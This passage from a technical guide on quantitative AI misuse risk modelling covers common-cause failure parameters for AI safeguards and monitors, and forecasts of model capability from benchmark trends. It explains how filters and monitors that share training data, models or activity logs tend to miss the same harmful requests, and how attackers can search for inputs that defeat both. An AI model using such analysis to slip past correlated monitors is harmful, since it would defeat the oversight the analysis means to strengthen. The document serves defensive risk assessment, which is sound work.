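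With the fault present, two of the reviewers wrongly approved 92.7% and 95.8% of the changes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 88.8% of cases, and both were actually wrong in 88.4%. Their errors were therefore practically independent when the fault was present. If such a fault affected only 1% of decisions, it would still account for about 70% of unsafe approvals.

He and Yu programmed these results into the simulation. The reviewers were random processes, not real AI models, and when the fault was present, each had a set chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The experiment is a useful template for a test and shows how large the effect of a shared fault could be, but not how often real reviewers would be misled. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test that with real models.

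The simulation also compared ways to reduce the dependence. Across several kinds of fault, giving each reviewer a separate source of evidence cut unsafe approvals from 97.3% to 6.7%. Adding reviewers who used the same evidence didn't help; even panels of seven approved nearly every unsafe change. AI monitors that all read the same activity log have the same weakness, so a misuse tree that includes them should have "the log is wrong" as one basic event that affects every monitor.

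Testers can also force an early step to succeed. Ríos-García and colleagues copied the opening steps of successful runs into an agent's history before a new attempt. In machine-learning tasks, one or two copied steps raised the success rate. In tasks such as working out a molecule's structure, agents improved only when they received a nearly complete solution. Early success may therefore help more with routine procedures than with steps that need fresh reasoning. But an agent given correct steps also has fewer chances to fail, so testers should score the later steps separately.

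### When to accept the assumption

Events that rely on the same AI model are at best conditionally independent given the model's capability. This assumption suits a tree with a narrowly defined attacker and target, in which the steps use different tools and success at one step only allows the attacker to try the next. The tests should also find no more dependence remaining after capability is fixed than chance would produce.

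Independence at a fixed capability θ is too strong an assumption for a tree that covers every ransomware group and every small business, or one with several safeguards that read the same data. In such trees, multiplying the events' probabilities at that θ still understates the chance that all the attacker's steps succeed, or that all the safeguards fail.

A capability band that is too wide can make events look dependent even when they are independent once capability is fixed. In the previous three-band tree, steps A and B are independent within each band. If the analyst merges the middle and high bands, the steps' average probabilities in the merged band are 0.175 and 0.275. Independence within that band would give a 0.048 probability that both steps succeed, but the actual probability is 0.065. An analyst might attribute this gap to a shared tool, although capability is the only cause.

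The total covariance between two events is the average of the covariances within each group plus the covariance between the group averages, a standard formula given by He and Yu. In the three-band tree, all the covariance between steps A and B comes from differences between the bands. Merging the top two bands moves about 45% of that covariance inside the merged band, where multiplying the two steps' probabilities leaves it out.

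Splitting the capability bands shows which kind of dependence is present, because it shrinks dependence caused by a wide band but not dependence caused by a shared tool or target. The analyst should check this before adding any other cause to the tree. Otherwise, a correction fitted to wide bands would count part of capability's effect twice if someone later narrowed the bands.

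## Add common-cause parameters for the dependence that remains

If some dependence remains after capability is fixed and the analyst can name its cause, that cause belongs in the tree. But analysts can rarely list every reason why two similar safeguards might fail together. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and valves, so they estimate how often failures are shared without modelling each reason.

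A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from one shared cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) limits the term to failures whose shared cause is not already in the reliability model. Common-cause parameters therefore cover only the shared causes that the rest of the fault tree leaves out.

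### The beta factor

The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's failures in which all its partners fail too. K. N. Fleming proposed it in 1975, and it was the first model of common-cause failure that risk analysts used in practice. The β that earthquake engineers use for the spread of a fragility curve is unrelated.

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability Q. A shared cause defeats both with probability βQ. Each also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q, and two such failures can coincide, so

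P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For example, testers send 10,000 harmful requests to two filters. Each filter misses 100 of them, and 10 requests get past both. Those 10 requests account for 20 of the 200 total misses, so β is 0.1. With Q = 0.01, the formula gives a probability of 0.0011 that both filters fail, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently.

The formula works for rare failures, but AI safeguards can fail much more often than pumps do. If Q is 0.8 and β is 0.1, it gives 0.60, which is less than the 0.64 for independent safeguards. The mistake is that separate failures matter only when the shared failure has not happened. Allowing for this gives

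P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² / (1 − βQ)

The answer for Q = 0.8 is then just over 0.64. For the two filters, the correction makes no visible difference.

### Greek letters for larger groups

The beta factor assumes that a shared failure always hits the whole group. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this gives reasonable results for up to three or four components but is too pessimistic for larger groups. Fleming and A. M. Kalinowski extended it in 1983 with the *multiple Greek letter model*. In a group of four:

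- β is the chance that a component's failure is shared with at least one partner.
- γ is the chance that a failure shared by two components also reaches a third.
- δ is the chance that a failure shared by three also reaches the fourth.

A shared cause then defeats all four components with probability βγδQ. It defeats one particular set of three, and not the fourth, with probability βγ(1 − δ)Q/3, and one particular pair alone with probability β(1 − γ)Q/3. The last two expressions divide by three because each component belongs to three pairs and three sets of three.

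Suppose four AI monitors each check the same 10,000 harmful actions, and each misses 50:

| Monitors that miss the same action | Actions | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 160 | 160 |
| Two | 10 | 20 |
| Three | 4 | 12 |
| Four | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 176 | 200 |

Of the 200 misses, 40 are shared, so β = 0.2. Of those 40, 20 involve at least three monitors, so γ = 0.5, and 8 of those 20 involve all four, so δ = 0.4. With Q = 0.005, the probability that all four miss an action is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0002. Using β alone would give 0.001, five times too high. Assuming independence would give less than one in a billion.

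These parameters apply only to a group of the same size. Any two of the monitors share about 11% of their misses on average, so an analyst who kept β = 0.2 after removing two monitors would overstate the dependence between the remaining two.

### Alpha factors and the data behind them

Ali Mosleh and N. O. Siu introduced the *alpha-factor model* in 1987. It counts failure events instead of failed components. The factor αₖ is the fraction of events in which exactly k components fail. Across the monitors' 176 failure events, α₁ is 91%, α₂ is 5.7%, α₃ is 2.3% and α₄ is 1.1%.

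In a group of m components, the probability that a particular set of k fails together is

Qₖ = k αₖ Q / (C × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ))

Here C is the number of ways to choose a component's k − 1 partners from the other m − 1. For all four monitors, C is 1 and the formula gives 4 × 0.0114 × 0.005 / 1.136 = 0.0002, the same result as with the Greek letters. The two models contain the same information, but the uncertainty in the alphas is easier to work out. Four monitors missing one action is a single observation, and counting it as four would overstate the amount of data.

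O'Connor and Mosleh point out in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause* that the alpha-factor model is among the most widely adopted common-cause models. The US nuclear regulator supports it with a database and software. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database and currently updates the parameters every five years from fifteen years of plant records.

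Even this industry is running short of data on common-cause failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events in American plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The whole group of components failed completely in only two of those 13.

Values also differ between kinds of equipment, although the 1989 guidance found that beta factors did not seem to vary much even between very different components. In the newer data, the typical alpha factors for strainers, which keep debris out of pipes, are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower. A value taken from pumps may therefore be unreliable for strainers, and even more so for AI monitors.

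### Why one beta cannot stand in for capability

An analyst might hope to skip the capability bands and let β account for all the dependence between safeguards. Suppose greater capability weakens two safeguards, so that each fails with probability 0.01 at low θ and 0.5 at high θ, and nothing else links them. The beta factor that would reproduce their joint probability is

β = (P(both fail) − Q²) / (Q × P(neither fails))

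The attack steps in an earlier example had the same two probabilities, so with a 10% chance of high θ, Q is again 0.059 and both safeguards fail with probability 0.0251. Neither fails with probability 0.907. The implied β is about 0.40. It changes with the capability distribution, although the safeguards stay the same:

| Probability of high θ | Q | Both fail | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 |
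| 1% | 0.015 | 0.0026 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.255 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.451 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

A fixed β therefore goes out of date whenever the analyst learns something about the model. Suppose the analyst sets β to 0.16 when high θ looks 1% likely. If a new model then raises that probability to 10% and the analyst updates Q but not β, the estimate is 0.012, less than half the true figure. If the analyst instead starts with a β of 0.40 and tests then show that θ is low, the estimate is about forty times too high.

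It also understates the benefit of adding safeguards. If high θ has a 10% probability, a third safeguard of the same kind would halve the chance that all of them fail, from 0.025 to 0.0125. The beta-factor model gives 0.024 instead, so the third safeguard looks almost useless.

β also can't link the safeguards to the rest of the tree. It applies to a group of similar components, whereas capability affects the attack steps and the number of attempts too. Because β can't be negative, it can't represent a safeguard that gets stronger while the attack steps get easier.

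The *binomial failure rate model*, also in the 1989 guidance, resembles capability more closely. In this model, occasional shocks hit the whole group, and each component then fails independently with the same probability. High θ in the example acts like such a shock, with a failure probability of 0.5. Early versions of the model underestimated how often large groups failed together, so its developers added a second, "lethal" shock that makes every component fail. Capability likewise may not account for all the shared failures.

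### Apply a beta within each band

It is better to model the effect of θ with the capability curves and use β only for the dependence that remains within each band. Suppose the two safeguards in the example are filters trained on the same data, and β is 0.1 in both bands. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 at low θ, and from 0.25 to 0.26 at high θ. If the probability of high θ is 10%, the overall probability that both fail rises from 0.025 to 0.027.

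The same β has very different effects in the two bands. When each filter fails once in a hundred requests, most joint failures come from shared causes. When each fails half the time, they often fail together by chance, so a few shared failures add little to the joint failure rate.

β doesn't have to be the same in every band. Earthquake engineers have a precedent in Zhou, Modarres and López Droguett (2018), in *A Study of Multi-Unit Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, who divided earthquakes into intervals of ground shaking and calculated a separate β for each. For three similar components, β was small in weak shaking and rose steeply as the shaking got stronger. Some of that rise may be coincidence, because a very strong earthquake breaks most components whether or not they share a weakness.

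Zhou and colleagues also examined a hypothetical site with two reactors. Their estimate of the frequency of core damage was only 8% lower when they assumed no correlation between matching components in the two reactors than when they assumed perfect correlation. The assumption mattered most at moderate levels of shaking, as the engineers whom Budnitz and colleagues consulted would have expected.

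For AI, a β that rises with θ would make sense if stronger attackers are better at finding inputs that defeat both filters. Without evidence of this, one value for all bands is simpler. The beta factor should apply only to safeguards that are alike in a relevant way, such as their training data or the model they run on, so a filter and a company's offline backups don't need one.

### Do not count the same dependence twice

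Test records that combine several levels of capability are a common source of double counting. In the two-filter example, pooled records with 10% of the tests at high θ would give a β of about 0.40, even though only capability links the filters. If the analyst then used 0.40 within each band, the calculated chance that both filters fail would be 0.035 instead of 0.025. At low θ alone, it would be about forty times too high.

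Splitting the records by band avoids this. Nuclear analysts have tried something similar by splitting alpha factors by cause of failure. The overall α is then an average of the separate ones, weighted by each cause's share of all failure events. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an overall α₂ of 1.07%, but 3.47% for failures with environmental causes. Similarly, a pooled α for AI safeguards depends on the share of recorded failures from each capability band.

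But splitting the data this way leaves fewer failures in each group, and for now Ma and colleagues prefer to separate the data by component type instead. Testers who don't have enough data for every capability band could start with one β for all bands, estimated from tests at a single level of θ.

A named cause can also be counted twice, once as a basic event and again in β. Suppose 6 of the 10 requests that got past both filters did so because a shared translation tool garbled them. If the tree already has "the translation tool fails" as a basic event, the analyst has to remove those 6 requests before estimating anything else. Each filter then has 94 misses, of which 4 are shared, and β falls from 0.1 to about 0.04.

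Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems in nuclear plants. They treat the joint failure of redundant copies of a program as a common-cause failure in the usual sense, but they model a single digital failure that disables several pieces of equipment as an explicit dependence in the tree. An AI model that serves as both the input filter and the activity monitor is an example of the second kind.

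Overlapping groups are harder to handle. If three monitors use the same underlying model and two of them also read the same log, standard methods may give two different probabilities for that pair failing together, one from each group, and software may add both. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022) uses a modified beta factor to avoid this. Each group gets its own β, which covers only failures of the entire group. If β is 0.1 for all three monitors and 0.2 for the pair, 30% of each paired monitor's failures are shared and 70% are independent. The group betas for any one monitor must add up to at most one.

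### Where AI values could come from

No accepted values of β, the Greek letters or the alpha factors exist for AI safeguards. The most useful source would be test records that show which safeguards failed on the same input. AISI's tests measure how long experts take to get past a whole system, not how its layers fail together. To measure that, testers have to send every attack to every safeguard separately and record each result, even when another safeguard would have blocked the attack first. Logs from normal use are a poor substitute, because a harmful request that passes every layer may never be noticed.

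Several details of the test affect the answer:

- *Coincidences.* Nuclear analysts can usually ignore independent failures that happen to coincide, because each failure is so rare. Suppose two AI filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and 20 get past both. Counting shared misses gives a β of 0.2, but about 10 of the 20 would be expected by chance. The formula for implied β gives 0.12.
- *Test order.* Testers may send an attack to the second filter only if the first one misses it. β is then roughly the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses, before any correction for chance. Putting those counts into the formula for filters tested side by side would nearly double β when it is small. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the same factor of two between plants that test all their backups at once and plants that test them in turn.
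- *Repeated attacks.* A thousand rewordings of one successful attack are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Testers should group attacks by method and check whether one method accounts for most of the shared failures.
- *The attacker's aim.* A pump's failures don't search for ways to break its backup, but criminals can look for requests that defeat both filters and reuse any they find. Testers should therefore also measure β with attackers who know about both safeguards.

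The nuclear industry's experience with software is closer to the AI case than its experience with pumps. As Bao and colleagues explain, software fails when a condition triggers a hidden defect. Identical copies contain the same defect, so they tend to fail together when they receive the same input, however many there are. Shared failures may therefore outnumber separate ones when the software is not diverse.

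Data on these failures are scarce too. Bao and colleagues therefore score a system on eight factors, from poor to ideal, and convert the total into a β between 0.001 and 0.999. The hardware method they adapted caps β at 0.3. Differences between the programs and between their inputs together account for almost half of the maximum score. The other factors include testing, safety culture and how well people understand the system.

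With middle scores on the other six factors, their table gives these values:

| Programs | Inputs | β |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 0.50 |
| Very different | Same | 0.26 |
| Very different | Very different | 0.02 |

The weights are expert judgements made for reactor control systems, and Bao and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method. The scores still suggest asking whether two AI monitors use the same underlying model and whether they read the same log. They are also consistent with He and Yu's simulation, in which separate evidence helped far more than extra reviewers.

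Scoring is an established practice where records are scarce. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that it is the normal way to set beta factors for Britain's gas-cooled reactors. For software, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds guidance on finding what could make separate systems fail together. Ma and colleagues describe a study, unfinished as of July 2026, of whether plant records can supply parameters for digital systems.

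### Run a range of betas

Until AI values exist, the analyst should calculate the tree with several values of β. The next table does this for the two filters, again with high θ at 10%:

| β within each band | Both fail, low θ | Both fail, high θ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.26 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.33 | 0.038 |
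| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.50 | 0.059 |

The average changes by a factor of 2.4 between the two extremes, independence within the band and safeguards that always fail together, so an analyst who knows nothing about β can still give a fairly narrow range. The figure for low θ changes by a factor of 100, so β would become one of the most important numbers in the tree if tests later showed that θ was low.

Test records can narrow the range. In the first filter test, only 10 requests got past both filters, so the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, even before allowing for attackers who look for shared weaknesses. For a group of three or more safeguards, β alone gives a cautious estimate, and the analyst can add γ and δ if that estimate would change the decision.

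It can be easier to find the value of β at which the decision changes. Suppose tests have shown that θ is low, and a developer will release a model only if both filters fail on fewer than one harmful request in 1,000. The filters meet this limit if β is below about 0.09. For two filters trained on the same data, the developer would need test results to justify a value that low.

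## Carry the estimate to the next model generation

By the time an analyst finishes a tree, a developer may have released a stronger model. To cover that model, the analyst has to forecast θ, which sets the weights of the capability bands, and judge how the capability curves behave at levels that nobody has tested. It helps to keep these two jobs apart because tests can largely settle θ soon after a release, but the shape of the curves may stay uncertain for years.

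### Turn a trend into a capability distribution

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capability index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. Adding 14 points to 174 gives a forecast of 188 for November 2027.

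A capability distribution also needs a spread, and the natural way to estimate it is to repeat the forecast from an earlier date and measure the error. The scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* allow this. Eight models set new records between September 2024 and November 2025, from o1-mini at 136.4 to Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. A straight line through their scores rises 13.5 points a year, and the scores lie about 1.3 points from it. Extended to November 2026, the line gives 167, seven points below the true record. The record is also above the standard 95% prediction interval of 161 to 172, which allows for error in the slope.

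The old scores lay close to the line because progress had been steady, so nothing in them indicated that the pace would change. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also explains that the whole index is refitted when new results arrive, but the resulting shifts are slight and probably explain little of the forecast error.

For a six-month forecast, an analyst might therefore allow an error of about 4 points, roughly half the one-year miss. The index is uncertain by perhaps 3 points, and the gap between what testers and attackers get out of a model could add another 5. If these errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(4² + 3² + 5²), or about 7 points. The 4-point figure rests on a single past miss, so the analyst should revise it as the results of more forecasts come in.

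### Test the trend against later models

The analyst also has to choose which trend to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later models, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. It judged the shapes mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

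On three of four capability measures, two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a coding test with few attempts and no tools, a single line predicted best. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models may not have improved as quickly at phishing and negotiation.

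Other forecasts have since met later models:

| Forecast | Looks ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the record index scores up to November 2025 | One year | 7 points too low |
| Anthropic's line through its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | To Opus 4.7 | 1 point too low |
| Time horizon doubles every 7 months, applied to models of 2024 and 2025 | One year | About 3 times too short |

The second row comes from a statement by Anthropic, quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's line rose 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index. In the third row, METR's original estimate implied that the time horizon grew 3.3-fold a year, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points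 corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a threefold error in the horizon equals about eight points.

All three forecasts were too low. The same forum post also expected growth in time horizons to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which hasn't held up so far. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

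Epoch AI's scores fit that estimate fairly well. The best Claude model gained about 14 points a year between June 2024 and November 2025, and about 25 a year from then to Fable 5.2. But nostalgebraist points out in a running comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024. On this reading, each company's pace doubled once, at different times, and Anthropic then took the lead. That would support projecting the faster pace forward, but not forecasting further doublings. In its assessment, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research, which could make progress faster still.

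One large jump is a poor basis for a trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if time horizons doubled every month after Mythos Preview, they would grow from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, which is more than five years of full-time work. The essay calls this unlikely.

### Loss and training compute are weaker guides

Some forecasters prefer to predict θ from what goes into a model. One candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns from rewards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's losses and proposed that developers use loss as a common measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied for Anthropic and published Anthropic's losses. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after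 pretraining, but objects that it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning.

Those gains can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a forecast based on loss would have ranked it higher, but it scored much lower, 137 against 149.

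The link between loss and capability can also change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An analyst who assumed that every drop of 0.022 adds 14 index points would have predicted a gain of about 100 points a year at the new pace. The actual increase in the record was about 20.

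Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a similar weakness. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), he added that outsiders had generally overestimated this compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

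If forecasters fitted the relationship between compute and capability to compute estimates that were too high, they credited each unit of compute with too little capability and would underrate other models trained as efficiently as Claude. Even a correct relationship goes out of date as algorithms improve, so a forecast of compute needs a separate forecast of algorithmic progress. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may still reach the high band. Compute still matters, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more.

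An index of test results is therefore the better basis for forecasting θ, provided the analyst uses only one, because Anthropic's version and Epoch AI's sometimes disagree. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks.

### Change the weights and solve the tree again

Suppose the worked tree's three capability bands are divided at 176 and 183 on Epoch AI's index, and attackers always use the best public model. For the year from November 2026, the analyst can use the capability expected at the midpoint, May 2027, which is 181 on the 14-point trend. With a standard deviation of 7, the probabilities of the bands, from lowest to highest, are 24%, 37% and 39%, or roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The old weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit a distribution centred on 174.

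| | Low θ | Middle θ | High θ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year within the band | 0.003 | 0.08 | 1 | |
| Old weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Old contribution | 0.0018 | 0.024 | 0.1 | **0.126** |
| New weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New contribution | 0.0006 | 0.032 | 0.4 | **0.433** |

The expected number of attacks more than triples, from one every eight years to almost one every two years, although no curve has changed. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year rises from 8.8% to 28%.

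The choice of trend matters a lot. At 25 points a year, the forecast for May 2027 would be 186.5 instead of 181, and the expected number of attacks would be about 0.71. An analyst who can't choose between the two trends should take a weighted average of the results, which also widens the capability distribution.

Carrying forward a correction factor to save time would be a mistake, because the factor changes with the weights. With the old weights, the banded answer was 2.6 times the product of the averages. With the new weights, the product is 0.32 and the banded answer is only 1.4 times as high. Applying the old factor would give 0.82, almost twice the correct answer.

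### The curves are least certain where the risk is

The high band now accounts for 92% of the expected attacks. Halving the chance of step A in that band would remove 0.2 attacks a year, while halving it in the low band would remove 0.0003. But analysts have the least evidence about the high band, because they can't yet observe attacks with such models and current benchmarks may saturate before models reach that band. Epoch AI calculates its index for a single field only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure.

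An invented example shows how much can depend on the curve's shape. Testers measure one attack step with three models and find success rates of about 2% at θ = 160, 5% at 167 and 10% at 174. Four curves fit these results reasonably well:

| Curve | 160 | 167 | 174 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 4.8% | 10% | 31% |
| Logistic | 2% | 4.5% | 10% | 38% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
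| The same, with a threshold at 185 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 70% |

The ceiling would make sense if only 12% of companies have a flaw that today's models can exploit. The threshold would make sense if models above 185 could find previously unknown flaws, which would make most of the other companies vulnerable too. After one year of growth at the present trend, the curves differ by a factor of almost six. If an attack needs two such steps, its chance of success at 188 could be from 1.4% to 49%.

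More tests of existing models would hardly help. It would take well over a thousand trials at 167 to distinguish the plain logistic curve from the one with a ceiling, and tests of models below 185 could not reveal the threshold, however many were run. Choosing a normal curve instead of a logistic one makes little difference here. It is more useful to ask experts what stops today's models at this step and whether a stronger model would overcome it.

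The analyst can then assign weights to several curve shapes. If the same obstacle affects two steps, a simulation should draw one shape for both. With equal weights on the four curves, the average chance of success at 188 is 38%, and squaring it gives a 14% chance that both steps succeed. If both steps follow the same unknown curve, the correct chance is 19%. Uncertainty about shape is another source of dependence between the steps that remains after θ is fixed.

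Murray and colleagues found that human experts' risk estimates grew heavier-tailed at capability levels that no model had reached, meaning that the experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes. They seem to recognise how little they know about risk at these levels. The simulated experts' estimates did not grow heavier-tailed, and they were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high capability. An analyst who extends the curves with simulated experts alone will probably get too narrow a range.

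A heavy tail also raises the expected value above the most likely value. Suppose the true rate in the high band has a 90% chance of being 0.5 attacks a year and a 10% chance of being 5.5. The average is 1, as in the worked tree, but an analyst who used the most likely value would put the total at 0.23 instead of 0.433.

### What new weights leave out

The new weights account for a more capable model but assume that the rest of the world stays the same. The most obvious thing they leave out is a route to harm that isn't in the tree. The alternative route through steps C, D and E would add only about 0.09 attacks a year with the old weights, but 0.35 with the new ones. An analyst who reasonably ignored it last year would now miss almost half of the total. Analysts therefore have to reapply the cut-off to the original, complete tree, and they should ask what the new model makes possible that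 no cut set describes.

Safeguards may also differ from those the curve assumes, which fail 10% of the time in the high band. If new protections halved that rate, the total would fall from 0.433 to 0.23. If a developer released a high-band model with open weights and attackers removed all its safeguards, the high band would produce ten successful attacks a year and the total would be about four. One company's decision could therefore change the total more than a year of progress in θ.

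The number of attempts can change even if capability stays fixed. A model that only a few companies can offer in May could be cheap and familiar to criminals by December. Better algorithms could also let more developers build such models. backslashN worries that if frontier models need little compute, developers outside any monitoring scheme may soon be able to train dangerous ones. These possible changes are another reason to put a date on every curve, including λ(θ).

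The top band causes a less visible problem. It has no upper limit, so the worked tree treats models at 184 and 200 as equally dangerous. By November 2027, the 14-point trend would put 76% of the probability in this band and give a total of 0.78 attacks a year. If models above 190 led to three successful attacks a year instead of one, that total would double. Once the top band holds most of the probability, the analyst should divide it and estimate new figures for the upper part.

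### When to update and when to rebuild

The estimate goes out of date quickly. With a spread of 7 points and growth of 14 points a year, the expected yearly rate doubles in the first three months, from 0.12 to 0.25. A yearly review is too slow for a tree with curves this steep. It is better to update the weights whenever a new model takes the lead or attackers gain access to one, and otherwise at least every three months.

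Different findings call for different changes:

| New finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| A new leading model, or better tests of the current one | The weights |
| Two forecasts in a row miss on the same side of their 90% intervals | The trend, as well as its spread |
| The first test of an attack step at a higher θ | That step's curve, and others that rely on the same assumption |
| A developer adds safeguards or releases a model's weights | The safeguard curve, without waiting for incidents |
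| Leading models saturate the benchmarks behind θ | The measure of θ, and every curve fitted to it |
| An attack succeeds by a route that is not in the tree | The tree itself |
| More incidents than any band can explain | The tree itself |

The second row is a strict test. If the intervals are right, a forecast should fall below the lower limit 5% of the time and above the upper limit 5% of the time, so two misses on a given side should happen in about one of every 400 pairs.

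The last row needs a check that ordinary updating leaves out. Suppose three attacks succeed in the first six months. Bayesian updating would move almost all the probability to the high band, because the other bands make three attacks far less likely. The tree would then predict one attack a year. But even in the high band, the chance of three or more attacks in six months is only 1.4%, so it is more likely that some part of the tree is wrong. Before changing the weights, the analyst should check that at least one band makes the new evidence reasonably likely.

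In a rebuild, the analyst can often keep curves that have a stated date, assumed safeguards and a written reason, and a reviewer can use the reason to see which curves a new finding undermines. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list tracking such assumptions among the field's open questions, and they argue that risk models need institutions able to maintain them. Until such institutions exist, the analyst can at least record every forecast of θ and of test results before a model comes out. Each release then adds one more forecast error that the analyst can use to set the spread of the next forecast.
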